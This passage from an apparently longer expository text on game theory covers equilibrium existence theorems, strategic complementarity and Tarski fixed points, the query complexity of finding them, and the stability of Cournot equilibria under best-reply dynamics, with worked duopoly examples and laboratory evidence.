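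Leo Simon and William Zame proposed in 1990 to treat the rule for ties as part of the solution. Where payoffs jump, they specify a set of possible payoff pairs, one for each way of dividing the market. If the strategy sets are compact and these sets are bounded, non-empty and convex, with a closed graph, then the game has a mixed equilibrium for at least one choice of division. For the firms with costs of 10 and 20, an equilibrium exists if all buyers go to firm 1 in a tie. Firm 1's best reply to 20 is then 20, and (20, 20) is an equilibrium. So is every other common price from 10 to 20, since firm 2 sells nothing there and would lose money by undercutting. The theorem is useful when the tie rule is a modelling convenience, but not when it is a fact about the market, because buyers who see two equal prices may have no reason to prefer the firm with lower costs.

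Philip Reny's 1999 theorem leaves the payoffs unchanged and can establish an equilibrium without randomising. A player can *secure* an amount at a pair of strategies if they have a strategy that earns at least that much against the other player's strategy in the pair and against every strategy close enough to it. Suppose the players' strategies approach a pair that is not an equilibrium, and their payoffs approach some limits. The game is better-reply secure if, in every such case, at least one player can secure more than their own limit at that pair. Such a game has an equilibrium in pure strategies if its strategy sets are compact and convex and each player's payoff is quasi-concave in their own strategy.

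Price competition between two firms with equal costs of 30 satisfies these conditions, even though the firms have no best reply to many prices. For example, as both prices approach 50, total profit approaches 1,400, so at least one firm's profit approaches no more than 700. That firm can secure 1,349 by charging 49, because it still undercuts its rival if the rival's price changes slightly. The theorem therefore guarantees an equilibrium, which is (30, 30).

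To look for mixed equilibria, one applies Reny's condition, better-reply security, to mixed strategies, whose expected payoffs are always quasi-concave. When the firms' costs are 10 and 20 and buyers split equally at equal prices, the condition fails at (20, 20), whether or not the firms can randomise. If firm 2 charges 20 and firm 1's price approaches 20 from below, their profits approach 1,000 and 0, and neither firm can secure more than that. Yet (20, 20) is not an equilibrium, because firm 1 earns 500 there and could earn almost 1,000 by charging slightly less. Blume's equilibrium still exists, so better-reply security, like Debreu's conditions, is sufficient but not necessary.

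## Using the direction in which best replies move

In the duopoly with a fixed cost, the reaction curves jump, but they only fall as the rival's output rises. In a two-player game, a consistent direction like this is enough to prove that an equilibrium exists, even if payoffs have several peaks, reaction curves have gaps and strategies come in whole units. The strategies only need an order, such as from low output to high.

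Two players' strategies are strategic complements if raising either one raises the other player's best reply, and strategic substitutes if raising either one lowers it. Jeremy Bulow, John Geanakoplos and Paul Klemperer introduced these terms in 1985. Prices are often complements, because a firm can charge more when its rival does. Quantities are usually substitutes.

### Increasing differences

Player 1's payoff has increasing differences if, for any two strategies x′ > x, the benefit of moving up from x to x′,

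u1(x′, y) − u1(x, y),

never shrinks as y rises. If the payoff is smooth and strategies are numbers, this means that the derivative ∂²u1/∂x∂y is never negative.

The condition does not restrict the part of the payoff that depends on x alone. In *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, Milgrom and Roberts (1990) give the example of two countries that choose levels of arms x and y. Country 1's payoff is B(x − y) − C(x), where B is concave, so an extra weapon is worth more to a country that is further behind. The cost C can have any shape, because C(x′) − C(x) is the same for every y.

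In 1978 Donald Topkis proved that increasing differences make best replies rise. Suppose that x is a best reply to y, and that x′ is a best reply to a higher strategy y′ but is lower than x. Then x does at least as well as x′ against y. By increasing differences, its advantage over x′ is at least as large against y′. But that advantage cannot be positive, because x′ is a best reply to y′. The advantage must therefore be zero against both y and y′, so x and x′ are both best replies to each. A best reply can therefore fall only when there is a tie, and the largest and smallest best replies never fall as y rises.

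Since best replies depend only on how a player ranks strategies, it is enough that some increasing transformation of the payoff has increasing differences. Milgrom and Roberts take logarithms of profits to cover firms that compete on price and whose customers become less price-sensitive when the rival charges more. If a strategy consists of several numbers, raising one of them must also never reduce the benefit of raising another. Whether these conditions hold can then depend on how one orders the strategies. An arms race over several years satisfies them if one orders strategies by the stock of arms in each year, but not by yearly spending.

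### Replying from the top and from the bottom

Suppose that both payoffs are continuous and have increasing differences, and that each player chooses from a closed interval or a finite set of numbers. One can then find an equilibrium by repeated replies:

1. Let x₀ and y₀ be the highest strategies. Let xₙ₊₁ be player 1's largest best reply to yₙ, and yₙ₊₁ player 2's largest best reply to xₙ.
2. Nothing lies above the top, so x₁ ≤ x₀ and y₁ ≤ y₀. Since largest best replies never fall as the other's strategy rises, x₂ ≤ x₁ and y₂ ≤ y₁, and so on. Both sequences keep falling or stay put, so they approach limits x̄ and ȳ.
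3. Since payoffs are continuous, best replies remain best replies in the limit, as in Nash's proof. So x̄ and ȳ are best replies to each other, and (x̄, ȳ) is an equilibrium.
4. Let (x, y) be any other equilibrium. Since y ≤ y₀, x is at most the largest best reply to y₀, which is x₁. In the same way y ≤ y₁. Repeating this step shows that (x, y) lies below every pair in the sequence, and so below (x̄, ȳ).

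The limit reached from the highest strategies is therefore the largest equilibrium. Starting from the lowest strategies and using the smallest best replies gives the smallest equilibrium.

For example, suppose two firms sell similar products that cost 30 per unit, and they choose prices between 30 and 75. Firm 1 sells 120 − 2p1 + p2 units, and firm 2's demand has the same form. In firm 1's profit, (p1 − 30)(120 − 2p1 + p2), the rival's price appears only in the term (p1 − 30)p2, so profit has increasing differences. Firm 1's best reply is 45 + p2/4. If both firms start at 75 and repeatedly switch to their best replies, their prices fall to 63.75, 60.94 and 60.23. If they start at 30, their prices rise to 52.50, 58.13 and 59.53. Both sequences approach 60, so (60, 60) is both the largest and the smallest equilibrium, and therefore the only one. Milgrom and Roberts prove that the largest and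 smallest equilibria also bound the players' rationalizable strategies.

Step 3 requires continuity, but a theorem that Alfred Tarski published in 1955 does not. A complete lattice is an ordered set in which every subset has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. Closed intervals and finite sets of numbers are examples. Tarski proved that every rising function f from a complete lattice to itself has a fixed point. Let s be the least upper bound of all x with f(x) ≥ x. For each such x, f(s) ≥ f(x) ≥ x, so f(s) is also an upper bound. Since s is the least upper bound, f(s) ≥ s. Applying f gives f(f(s)) ≥ f(s), so f(s) is one of these x, and f(s) ≤ s because s is an upper bound. Hence f(s) = s.

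Applying this fixed-point theorem to the composed map that takes the largest best reply at each step proves that an equilibrium exists whenever largest best replies exist and never fall as the other player's strategy rises. The proof uses no distances, limits or convex sets. On an interval, the graph of the map starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it. A function that never falls can jump only upward, so the graph cannot get from above the diagonal to below it without meeting it.

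### Reversing one player's order

If both best replies are decreasing, raising x lowers player 2's reply y, which in turn raises player 1's reply. The composed map is therefore increasing, so Tarski's theorem applies. Alternatively, one can reverse the order of one player's strategies. If firm 2 chooses how much output to hold back instead of how much to produce, both best replies are increasing, and the results for strategic complements apply. Yildiz (2010) uses this method for a Cournot duopoly in *14.126 Lecture Notes on Supermodular Games*.

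The device covers a duopoly with almost any costs. Suppose that the price is 120 minus total output and that making more never costs less. No output above 60 then earns more than 60 does, so one can cap outputs at 60, which keeps the price from falling below zero. If firm 1 raises its output from x to x′, its profit changes by

x′(120 − x′) − x(120 − x) − (x′ − x)q2 − [C(x′) − C(x)].

The rival's output q2 appears only in the term −(x′ − x)q2, so the change falls as q2 rises, whatever the cost function C. According to Milgrom and Roberts, Xavier Vives showed that the device works for all continuous costs and for any demand under which one firm's extra output lowers the other's marginal revenue.

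Suppose, for example, that each firm can make 20 units in its existing plant and must spend 144 on a second plant to make more. Each unit costs 30 in either plant. Profit then drops abruptly just above 20 units, so it is not quasi-concave. Firm 1 opens the second plant if firm 2 produces less than 26:

R1(q2) = {(90 − q2)/2} if q2 < 26, {20, 32} if q2 = 26, {20} if 26 < q2 ≤ 50, and {(90 − q2)/2} if q2 > 50.

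If firm 1 starts at zero, firm 2's best reply is 45, firm 1's reply to that is 20, firm 2's next reply is 35, and firm 1 stays at 20. If firm 1 starts at 60, it moves to 37.5 and then to 35, where it stays, and firm 2 ends at 20. The equilibria are (20, 35) and (35, 20). The firm with two plants earns 1,081 and the other earns 700.

### Three players, and replies that move in opposite directions

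When three firms compete on quantity, reversing the order of some firms' quantities cannot make every pair of firms complements. Reversing firm 2's order makes it a complement to firms 1 and 3, but firms 1 and 3 are still substitutes. Reversing firm 3's order too makes firms 1 and 3 complements but turns firms 2 and 3 back into substitutes.

A game with three players whose best replies all fall may have no equilibrium unless the players randomise. Let each player choose 0 or 1. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. With only two choices, at least two players must choose the same number, and one of them wants to differ from the other. If there are only two players and both want to differ, (0, 1) and (1, 0) are both equilibria. Cournot competition among three or more firms usually has an equilibrium for another reason. Vives and Vravosinos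 (2024) explain in *Strategic complementarity in games* that each firm's profit depends only on its own output and total output, so falling replies are again enough for an equilibrium if the reaction curves have no gaps.

A two-player game may have no pure equilibrium if one best reply rises and the other falls. In the game of approach and avoidance, for example, the composed map falls and jumps over the diagonal, so it has no fixed point. Reversing one player's order does not help, because it changes the direction of both best replies, and one still rises while the other falls.

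Echenique (2001), in *A Characterization of Strategic Complementarities*, shows that the same is true of matching pennies, and that any game with two or more equilibria in pure strategies has an order under which best replies rise. The order makes one equilibrium the lowest pair of strategies and another the highest, and leaves all the other pairs unranked against one another. It doesn't help find equilibria, because constructing it requires already knowing two of them, and every pair of strategies lies between those two. Complementarity is therefore informative only when the order comes from the problem, as with prices or outputs.

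### Replies that are only partly monotone

A composed map has a fixed point as long as it never jumps downward, even if it falls in places. Amir and De Castro (2013), in *Nash Equilibrium in Games with Quasi-Monotonic Best-Responses*, use this to prove that an equilibrium exists in two-player games where each strategy is a single number from a closed interval. They require one player's reaction function to be continuous and rising. The other's may rise and fall but must never jump downward, so the composed map has no downward jumps either. They also prove a version for substitutes, where one reaction function is continuous and falling and the other never jumps upward.

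The rising reaction function must be continuous. Adapting one of Amir and De Castro's examples, suppose player 1's best reply to y is 1 − y. Player 2's best reply to x is x/2 if x is below 1/2, (1 + x)/2 if x is above 1/2, and either 1/4 or 3/4 if x is exactly 1/2. Player 2's reply rises and player 1's is continuous, but the composed map falls from 3/4 to 1/4 at x = 1/2 and never meets the diagonal, so there is no equilibrium.

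Two identical players have a symmetric equilibrium if their shared reaction function has no downward jumps. The function must then meet the diagonal at some x, and (x, x) is an equilibrium. In a Cournot duopoly, the reaction function has no downward jumps if marginal cost never falls as output grows, because a firm then never cuts its output by more than its rival's increase. John Roberts and Hugo Sonnenschein used this argument in 1976 to prove that symmetric Cournot equilibria exist. For the firms with a second plant, the reaction function jumps from 32 down to 20 when the rival's output reaches 26, so it skips the diagonal and both equilibria are asymmetric.

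### How several equilibria lie relative to one another

Suppose strategies are complements and there are several equilibria. If best replies are unique, then of any two equilibria, the one with the higher strategy for player 1 never has the lower strategy for player 2. If a player can have several best replies to the same strategy, there may be two equilibria (x, y) and (x′, y′) with x > x′ but y < y′. Echenique (2003), in *The equilibrium set of two-player games with complementarities is a sublattice*, proves that (x, y′) and (x′, y) are then equilibria too, as long as any two strategies of the same player are comparable.

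The proof applies Topkis's argument once to each player. Player 1's best reply falls from x to x′ while player 2's strategy rises from y to y′. This can happen only if x and x′ are best replies to both y and y′. By the same reasoning, y and y′ are best replies to both x and x′, so all four combinations are equilibria. The argument does not work with three players, because player 1 then faces a pair of strategies, and neither of two such pairs need be higher than the other. With any number of players, complementarity still guarantees that some equilibrium lies above any two given ones, but it may be higher than the combination of each player's larger strategy.

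With substitutes, by contrast, no equilibrium is higher than another for both players, as Roy and Sabarwal (2007) show in *On the (Non-)Lattice Structure of the Equilibrium Set*. If one were, at least one player would have a best reply that did not fall when the other's strategy rose. A game with substitutes therefore has at most one symmetric equilibrium.

The condition must hold whichever best replies the players choose, so ties matter here too. In the game of naming shares of a dollar, both players demand more in the equilibrium (1, 1) than in (1/2, 1/2), because a player's best reply can rise from 1/2 to 1 when the other player's demand rises by the same amount.

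These patterns also determine whether the players agree on which equilibrium is best. Milgrom and Roberts show that if strategies are complements and each player benefits when the other's strategy rises, both prefer the largest equilibrium. In a Cournot duopoly, each firm prefers the equilibrium in which it produces most and its rival least.

### How equilibria shift with a parameter

Suppose a payoff depends on a parameter t, such as a tax or the value of a prize, and raising t never reduces the benefit of choosing a higher strategy. By Topkis's argument, each player's largest best reply never falls as t rises. The sequence that starts from the top then has terms at least as high as before, so its limit is too. The same holds for the sequence from the bottom. The largest and smallest equilibria therefore never fall as t rises, though they may jump.

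The same result applies to a Cournot duopoly if we reverse the order on firm 2's quantities. When firm 2's unit cost rises, firm 1 produces at least as much as before and firm 2 produces no more than before in both extreme equilibria. This is what happened in the standard duopoly when firm 2's unit cost rose from 30 to 48.

Equilibria between the extremes can move the other way. Peter Diamond's search model of 1982 describes people who put effort into finding trading partners, where each person's effort pays off more when others search too. Yildiz uses a simplified version, which also works with two players. Each chooses an effort between 0 and 1, and player 1's payoff is

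u1 = θ x g(y) − x²/2,

where θ is the value of a match and g rises from 0 to 1. The best reply is θg(y), which rises with y and θ. Every equilibrium is symmetric, since x > y would imply θg(y) > θg(x), which is impossible when g rises. Let g(y) = 3y² − 2y³. If θ is below 8/9, neither player searches. Above that value there are three equilibria:

| Value of a match, θ | Smallest equilibrium | Middle equilibrium | Largest equilibrium |
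|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |

When a match becomes more valuable, effort rises in the largest equilibrium and stays at zero in the smallest, but it falls in the middle one. There, each player searches only because the other does. When matches are worth more, a given effort is a best response to less effort from the other player, so the two efforts are best responses to each other at a lower level.

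The largest equilibrium also increases by more than each player's direct response. If θ rises to 1 while one player's effort stays at 5/6, the other's best reply is about 0.93. Each player then responds to the other's extra effort, and both efforts rise to 1. Yildiz calls this a multiplier effect.

The middle equilibrium is therefore unreliable for predicting the effect of a change. If both players are at 2/3 when θ rises to 1, their next best replies are 0.74 and then 0.83, and their efforts approach 1, not 1/2. Vives and Vravosinos show more generally that after t increases, best replies starting from any old equilibrium lead to a new one at least as high.

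### What it costs to find a Tarski fixed point

If each strategy is a single number, binary search finds an equilibrium quickly. Let f be the composed map and m the middle strategy. If f(m) ≥ m, there is a fixed point at m or above, and otherwise there is one below m. Each repetition of this test halves the range, so a million possible prices need only about 20 evaluations of f.

This finds an equilibrium, but not necessarily the largest. A rising map can leave the lowest strategy and one other in place and send every other strategy one step down. Finding that second fixed point may require checking almost every strategy. Starting from the top always finds the largest equilibrium, but it can take as many steps as there are strategies.

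The problem becomes harder when a strategy consists of several numbers, as when each firm sets prices for k products. Solving a two-player game with complementarities, in which each player chooses k numbers with n possible values each, is computationally equivalent to finding a Tarski fixed point in k dimensions. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) attribute this result to Kousha Etessami and colleagues in *Bootstrapping Classical and Quantum Query Lower Bounds for Finding Tarski Fixed Points*. Researchers measure the difficulty by the number of queries needed, where each query evaluates the map at one point.

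In two to four dimensions, the number of queries grows like (log n)². For general dimension k, it was known until this year only to lie between (log n)² and a power of log n that grew in proportion to k. *Tarski Fixed Points in Quasi-FPT Queries* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed that the exponent grows only with the logarithm of k. Its algorithm needs at most about 5ᵏ(log n)^⌈log₂ k⌉ queries, and no algorithm can reduce the exponent below about half of ⌈log₂ k⌉. So no method that only evaluates the map can keep the number of queries polynomial in both k and log n.

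Liu and Wang (2026), in *Dimension Amplification for Tarski Fixed-Point Query Lower Bounds*, independently showed that the exponent of log n must grow with the number of dimensions. They start from a binary search for an unknown threshold and hide the answer to each comparison at the fixed point of a separate, smaller problem. An algorithm has to solve one of these smaller problems for every comparison, so the query counts multiply. Encoding this search in a single rising map increases the number of dimensions from d to 4d + 1 and adds a factor of log n to the number of queries needed. Nine dimensions need about (log n)³ queries, and 37 dimensions need about (log n)⁴.

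The new algorithm matters mainly for theory. With 16 prices per firm, the factor 5ᵏ alone is about 150 billion. If each price has 1,000 possible values, starting from the highest prices and applying the map repeatedly takes at most about 16,000 rounds, because each round lowers at least one price by at least one step.

These limits apply to algorithms that can only evaluate the map. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (Batziou, Hollender and colleagues, 2026) shows that even an algorithm that can also read the program computing the map cannot run in polynomial time if certain cryptographic assumptions hold. Under the strongest of these assumptions, the time needed for an input of size M grows roughly like M to a power proportional to log M. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the first version of the argument, which was very complex, and the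 researchers simplified and extended it.

A fast algorithm for finding Tarski fixed points would also have solved several long-standing problems. One is how to quickly solve simple stochastic games, in which two players move a token around a network and chance decides some of the moves. It is still unknown whether these games can be solved quickly by another method.

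## Checking whether the equilibrium is unique and stable

After a search finds one equilibrium, one still has to check whether there are others and whether players who keep replying to each other would end up at the one found. An existence proof does not settle either question, but if each strategy is a single number, one can settle both with the slopes of the two reaction functions.

### Why a product below 1 leaves only one crossing

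If x rises by a small amount, player 2's reply changes by R2′(x) times that amount, and player 1's reply to that changes by R1′(y) times as much again. The slope of the composed map at x is therefore the product

s = R1′(y) × R2′(x), where y = R2(x).

Let D(x) = R1(R2(x)) − x. D is zero exactly at player 1's equilibrium strategies, and its slope there is s − 1. If s is below 1 at every equilibrium, D changes from positive to negative at each one. If there were two equilibria with none between them, D would be negative just after the first and positive just before the second, so it would be zero somewhere in between, which is a contradiction. Therefore there is only one equilibrium.

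It isn't necessary to solve for the reaction functions. Differentiating player 1's first-order condition gives

R1′(y) = −(∂²u1/∂x∂y) / (∂²u1/∂x²).

In the duopoly where machine wear adds a cost of e^(q/10), the slope of each firm's best response lies between −1/2 and 0. The product of the two slopes never exceeds 1/4, so the equilibrium that the numerical search found, with each firm producing about 29.4, is the only one.

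The uniqueness argument needs continuous reaction functions. In the duopoly with a fixed cost of 800, the product of the reaction functions' slopes is 1/4 at (30, 30) and zero at (45, 0) and (0, 45), yet there are three equilibria. A continuous composed map would have to cross the diagonal with a slope above 1 between these equilibria, but here the map jumps up over the diagonal twice instead.

For a continuous example with a steep crossing, suppose each firm can make up to 45 units, and its marginal cost starts at 84 and falls by 1.2 with each unit. Firm 1's profit is q1(36 − q2) − 0.4q1², and its best reply is 45 − 1.25q2, or zero if q2 is 36 or more. The equilibria are (20, 20), (45, 0) and (0, 45). At (20, 20), the product of the best-reply slopes is 1.5625.

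*The Index +1 Principle* (McLennan, 2016) describes the general pattern. A crossing has index +1 if s is below 1 and index −1 if s is above 1. As in nondegenerate finite games, the indices add up to +1, so the number of crossings is odd. When strategies consist of several numbers, the sign of a determinant built from the slopes replaces the sign of 1 − s. Showing that any equilibrium must have index +1 therefore proves that there is only one.

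### When alternating replies converge

Suppose now that the *absolute value* of the product is at most some constant c < 1 for every x, not only at the crossings. Applying the composed map to any two strategies then multiplies the distance between them by at most c. Since the map leaves the equilibrium strategy x\* unchanged, each round of replies multiplies the distance to x\* by at most c.

In the standard duopoly both slopes are −1/2, so the product is 1/4. If firm 1 starts at zero and the firms take turns, these are their outputs:

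| Round | Firm 1 | Firm 2's reply | Firm 1's error | Firm 2's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 45 | 30 | 15 |
| 2 | 22.5 | 33.75 | 7.5 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 28.125 | 30.94 | 1.875 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 29.53 | 30.23 | 0.47 | 0.23 |

Each firm's distance from its equilibrium output shrinks by a factor of four per round. If the product of the two reply slopes is between −1 and 1 only near the equilibrium, replies converge only from nearby starting points. In the game with falling marginal cost, which Cournot's stability argument does not cover, replies move away from (20, 20). If firm 1 starts at 21, its output rises to 21.6, 22.4, 23.8 and eventually 45, while firm 2 shuts down. If firm 1 starts at 19, it shuts down instead.

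The convergence argument carries over to strategies made up of many numbers. Suppose that player 1's best reply never moves more than L1 times as far as player 2's strategy does, and player 2's never more than L2 times as far as player 1's. If L1 × L2 is below 1, the composed map is a contraction, which shrinks all distances by at least a fixed factor. If two fixed points were a distance d apart, then d ≤ L1L2d, so d must be zero and there is at most one fixed point. From any starting point, each step is at most L1L2 times as long as the one before, so the steps add up to a finite distance and the strategies converge. Stefan Banach proved this in 1922. After a step of length r, the remaining distance is at most r × L1L2/(1 − L1L2), which gives a rule for when to stop. In the table, firm 1's step from 22.5 to 28.125 is 5.625 long, so firm 1 is then at most 1.875 from the equilibrium.

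### Revising at the same time

If two firms revise their outputs simultaneously, each replies to what the other produced in the previous period. Firm 1's output in period 3 depends on firm 2's in period 2, which depends on firm 1's in period 1. The process consists of two separate sequences of alternating replies, and whether it converges still depends on the product of the slopes of the best-response functions.

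But when a game has two equilibria, (x, y) and (x′, y′), the two sequences can converge to different ones. If the firms start at (x, y′), they alternate between (x, y′) and (x′, y) forever. In the game with falling marginal cost, both firms produce 45, the price collapses, both produce nothing, and then both return to 45.

With three firms, even a unique equilibrium may not be reached when each firm keeps choosing its best reply to its rivals' previous output. The economist Reghinos Theocharis studied this problem in 1960, assuming constant marginal costs and a price that falls linearly with total output. If a third firm joins the standard duopoly, each firm's best reply is half the difference between 90 and its rivals' total output, so each produces 22.5 in equilibrium. If each firm produces 10 units too many, its rivals together produce 20 too many, and its reply is 10 too low. In the next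 period all three are 10 too high again. Three firms that start at zero alternate between 0 and 45 forever. With n firms, the error in total output is multiplied by −(n − 1)/2 each period, so four firms move away from the equilibrium until their output hits zero.

According to Puu's *On the stability of Cournot equilibrium when the number of competitors increases* (2008), the economist Tord Palander published this condition twenty years before Theocharis. Puu objects that a firm with constant marginal cost can grow to any size, so the comparison adds more large firms instead of replacing a few large firms with many small ones. In his model, each firm has a capacity limit that falls as the number of firms rises, and the instability disappears. Stability also depends on timing. If the three firms revise one after another, each replying to the latest outputs, their outputs converge to 22.5.

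### Cycles and chaos

When both reaction functions rise or both fall, the composed map rises, so each player's successive replies move in one direction and cannot cycle. If one function rises and the other falls, the product of their slopes is negative. The equilibrium may then be unique, but if the product is below −1, each round of replies overshoots it by more than the last.

This happens in the lottery contest when the prizes are very unequal. If the prizes are worth V1 and V2, the product of the slopes at the equilibrium is

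s = −(V1 − V2)² / (4V1V2).

In a contest where each player's chance of winning is their share of total spending, the product of the slopes of the two best-response functions at the equilibrium falls below −1 when one prize is worth more than about 5.83 times the other. With prizes of 120 and 20, the only equilibrium is (14.7, 2.4). If player 1 starts at 10 and the players take turns best responding, player 1's spending soon alternates between about 5.3 and 19.5, and player 2's between 5.0 and 0.25. Player 2 spends almost nothing when player 1 spends a lot, player 1 then cuts back, and player 2 spends more again.

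The same equations describe a duopoly model that Puu proposed in 1991. Buyers spend a fixed total sum, so a firm's revenue is that sum times its share of total output. A ratio of 5.83 between the prizes corresponds to the same ratio between the firms' unit costs.

At slightly more unequal prizes, the cycle is replaced by much less regular behavior. With prizes of 125 and 20, the composed map rises from 0 to 20 as x goes from 0 to 5, then falls back to 0 as x goes from 5 to 20. If we call spending below 5 low and spending above 5 high, every amount between 0 and 20 can be reached in one step from one low amount and from one high amount. Working backwards, we can therefore find a starting amount that produces any finite list of lows and highs, even one taken from coin tosses. Small differences at the start also grow. If player 1 starts at 10, the amount twelve rounds later is 12.9, but if player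 1 starts at 10.1, it is 8.8.

David Rand proved in 1978 that hump-shaped reaction functions can make Cournot's process chaotic in this way. In that process, each firm assumes that its rival's output will stay the same. Dana and Montrucchio dropped this assumption in *Dynamic complexity in duopoly games* (1986). Their firms maximise discounted profits over an infinite future, and each firm's strategy is a best reply to the other's from every position the market could reach. When the firms move alternately, their outputs still follow a map much like Cournot's, and any pattern is possible if the firms give little weight to the future. As that weight goes to zero, the map becomes Cournot's own. So irregular output does not by itself show that firms are making mistakes.

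### What instability counts against an equilibrium

Real players may move only part of the way towards a best reply. Suppose player 1 moves a fraction k of the way each round, while player 2 still replies fully. Near the equilibrium, the error is multiplied by 1 + k(s − 1) per round instead of s. If s is above 1, this factor exceeds 1 for every positive k, so slowing down doesn't help. If s is below −1, a small enough k brings the factor between −1 and 1. In the contest with prizes of 120 and 20, s is about −1.04, so moving halfway makes the error about 48 times smaller each round.

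| Product of slopes | Full replies | Small steps towards the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Lead away | Lead away |
| Between −1 and 1 | Lead back | Lead back |
| Below −1 | Lead away | Lead back |

The two kinds of instability are worth treating differently. When the product of the best-response slopes is below −1, instability depends on how fast and in what order players adjust, as it does in Theocharis's result, but when the product is above 1 it does not. McLennan reports a similar general theorem for finite games, which Stefano Demichelis and Klaus Ritzberger proved in 2003. If an isolated equilibrium's index is not +1, it is not stable under any process in which players adjust only in directions that do not lower their own payoffs. McLennan proposes that economists should expect to observe only equilibria with index +1.

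When the product s of the best-response slopes is above 1, the equilibrium also moves in the opposite direction to a shift in the composed map. If a parameter t shifts the map up at the rate m, the equilibrium moves at the rate m/(1 − s), which is negative when s exceeds 1, as in the middle equilibrium of the search model.

McLennan calls his principle a guide, not a law. Index +1 doesn't guarantee stability. If two players each get a dollar for choosing the same one of three actions, the equilibrium in which both mix all three equally has index +1, but if either player drifts towards one action, the other does best to choose it too, which reinforces the drift. Index −1 also doesn't refute an equilibrium in a game that people play once. Two firms that both expect (20, 20) have no reason to leave it, whatever the slopes. The objection to it is that after a small error, sensible corrections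 move the players further away. That matters when players find an equilibrium by trial and error, and McLennan concedes that people who fully understood such an adjustment process would try to exploit it rather than follow it.

### Duopolies in the laboratory

Cox and Walker (1998), in *Learning to play Cournot duopoly strategies*, tested whether stability affects how people play. One of their duopolies had a single equilibrium, stable under best replies, in which both firms produce. The other had three, like the example with falling marginal cost: an unstable one in which both firms produce and two stable ones in which only one firm does. By McLennan's account, all but one of the sessions had 20 subjects in two groups, and the computer randomly matched members of the groups in each of 30 periods. According to EconPort's *Experiments on Cournot Competition*, the experiments also included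 fixed pairs.

After a few periods, subjects played the stable equilibrium of the first duopoly, with only small deviations. In the second, they played neither the unstable equilibrium nor the stable ones. McLennan counts the experiment as support for his principle, but it supports only the claim that people will not settle at a crossing with a product above 1, not the claim that they will settle at a stable equilibrium instead. In each stable equilibrium of the second duopoly, one firm earns nothing, and stability alone does not determine which subject should accept that. Subjects' choices on the way to equilibrium also did not match the learning models that Cox and Walker tested.

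Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2002), in *Stability of the Cournot Process*, tested experimentally for the explosion Theocharis predicted. Groups of four subjects, each acting as a firm, sold into a market where the price was 100 minus total output and each unit cost 1. In equilibrium each firm produces 19.8, for a total of 79.2. Subjects played 40 periods and had a calculator that gave the most profitable reply to any output by the others. There were two treatments, with six groups in each. In treatment A everyone could change output every period, so total output would swing between 0 and 198 if everyone always played a best reply. In treatment B each subject had to repeat the previous output with probability one third, which in theory is enough to make best replies converge.

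| | A (should diverge) | B (should converge) |
|---|---|---|
| Average total output, last 20 periods | 84.0 | 82.6 |
| Standard deviation of total output, first half | 13.6 | 16.4 |
| Standard deviation of total output, second half | 8.2 | 10.0 |
| Choices that moved exactly to the best reply | 5.2% | 5.4% |

Output did not diverge in any treatment, and average output did not differ significantly between treatments. Subjects usually moved towards the best reply but rarely all the way. A regression showed that they were mixing best replies with imitation of the other firms' average output. Pure best replies multiply total output's deviation from equilibrium by −1.5 each period, and pure imitation leaves it unchanged. With a weight α on best replies, the factor is 1 − 2.5α, which is stable for any α between 0 and 0.8. The estimates for treatment A imply a weight of about 0.57 and a factor of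 about −0.4.

Huck and colleagues noticed that their result differed from Cox and Walker's and left the reason open. The equilibria's indices may explain the difference. The four-firm equilibrium has index +1 and is unstable only if every firm moves all the way to its best response at once, and hardly any firm did that. Cox and Walker's unstable equilibrium has index −1 and stays unstable even when players adjust cautiously.

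Meeting the slope condition doesn't guarantee quick learning, though. Chen and Gazzale (2004), in *When Does Learning in Games Generate Convergence to Nash Equilibria*, had pairs of subjects announce prices for 60 rounds, with new partners each round. They varied a penalty, which changed player 2's reaction function but left the equilibrium at (16, 16). By their formulas, the product of the slopes was −0.5, −0.03, 0 and 0.25 at the four penalty levels, so alternating replies should converge at every level. Yet play converged significantly better at the last three levels than at the first. They call Cournot's best-reply process a relatively poor description of how people learn.

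Instability can also show up in individual choices without affecting the average. *A Simple Test of Learning Theory* reports an experiment with two games, each with three actions and a single equilibrium, which is mixed. Learning theory predicts that the equilibrium is stable in one game and unstable in the other. There were strong cycles in the data, but average play was close to equilibrium in both games.

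### Working from an estimate of the other player's replies

So far, both reaction functions have been known. A merging self-driving car has its own cost function but can only estimate, from simulations or past encounters, how another driver will respond. *Asymmetric Nash Seeking via Best–Response Maps* (Rabbani, Mojahed and Nazari, 2026) shows when this information is enough to find the equilibrium.

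Player 1 repeats two steps. It looks up player 2's reply to its current strategy, then, holding that reply fixed, takes a small step in the direction that lowers its own cost fastest. The reply must stay fixed because if player 1 accounted for how the reply would change, it would be solving a game in which it moves first.

The condition for a unique equilibrium uses three numbers. Let μ be the least curvature of player 1's cost in its own strategy, L12 the most that player 1's marginal cost can change per unit of change in player 2's strategy, and L2 the most that player 2's reply can change per unit of change in player 1's. The equilibrium is unique if

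μ > L12 × L2,

and with a small enough step size the procedure converges to it from any start. Since player 1's best reply moves at most L12/μ times as far as player 2's strategy, this is the contraction test again, with L1 = L12/μ. In the standard duopoly μ = 2, L12 = 1 and L2 = 1/2.

Now suppose the estimated reply is wrong by up to ε. Let d be the distance between the strategy at which player 1 ends up and the true equilibrium strategy. Player 1 is replying to something at most ε + L2d away from player 2's equilibrium strategy, so d ≤ L1(ε + L2d), and therefore

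d ≤ L1ε / (1 − L1L2).

For a duopolist, the resulting error in output is two thirds of ε. If firm 1 consistently overestimates firm 2's output by 3 units, it produces 28 instead of 30. Firm 2 then produces 31, and firm 1 could add only 2.25 to its profit of 868 by switching. But the denominator, 1 minus the product of the slopes, shrinks as that product approaches 1, and then even a small error in the estimate can move output far from equilibrium.

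Rabbani and colleagues prove a similar bound for their procedure, also proportional to ε. They tested the procedure on a simulated tug-of-war over a cart, in which player 1 chose a force for each of 15 time steps and player 2 responded along a curve. The game had μ = 0.35, L12 = 0.126 and L2 = 0.972, which satisfy the condition. With the exact curve, the procedure converged to the equilibrium. When they replaced the curve with a straight line, it settled near the equilibrium without reaching it. When they added constant errors of different sizes, the distance from the equilibrium grew roughly in proportion to the error and stayed below the bound, which is about 1.06ε for player 1 in this game.

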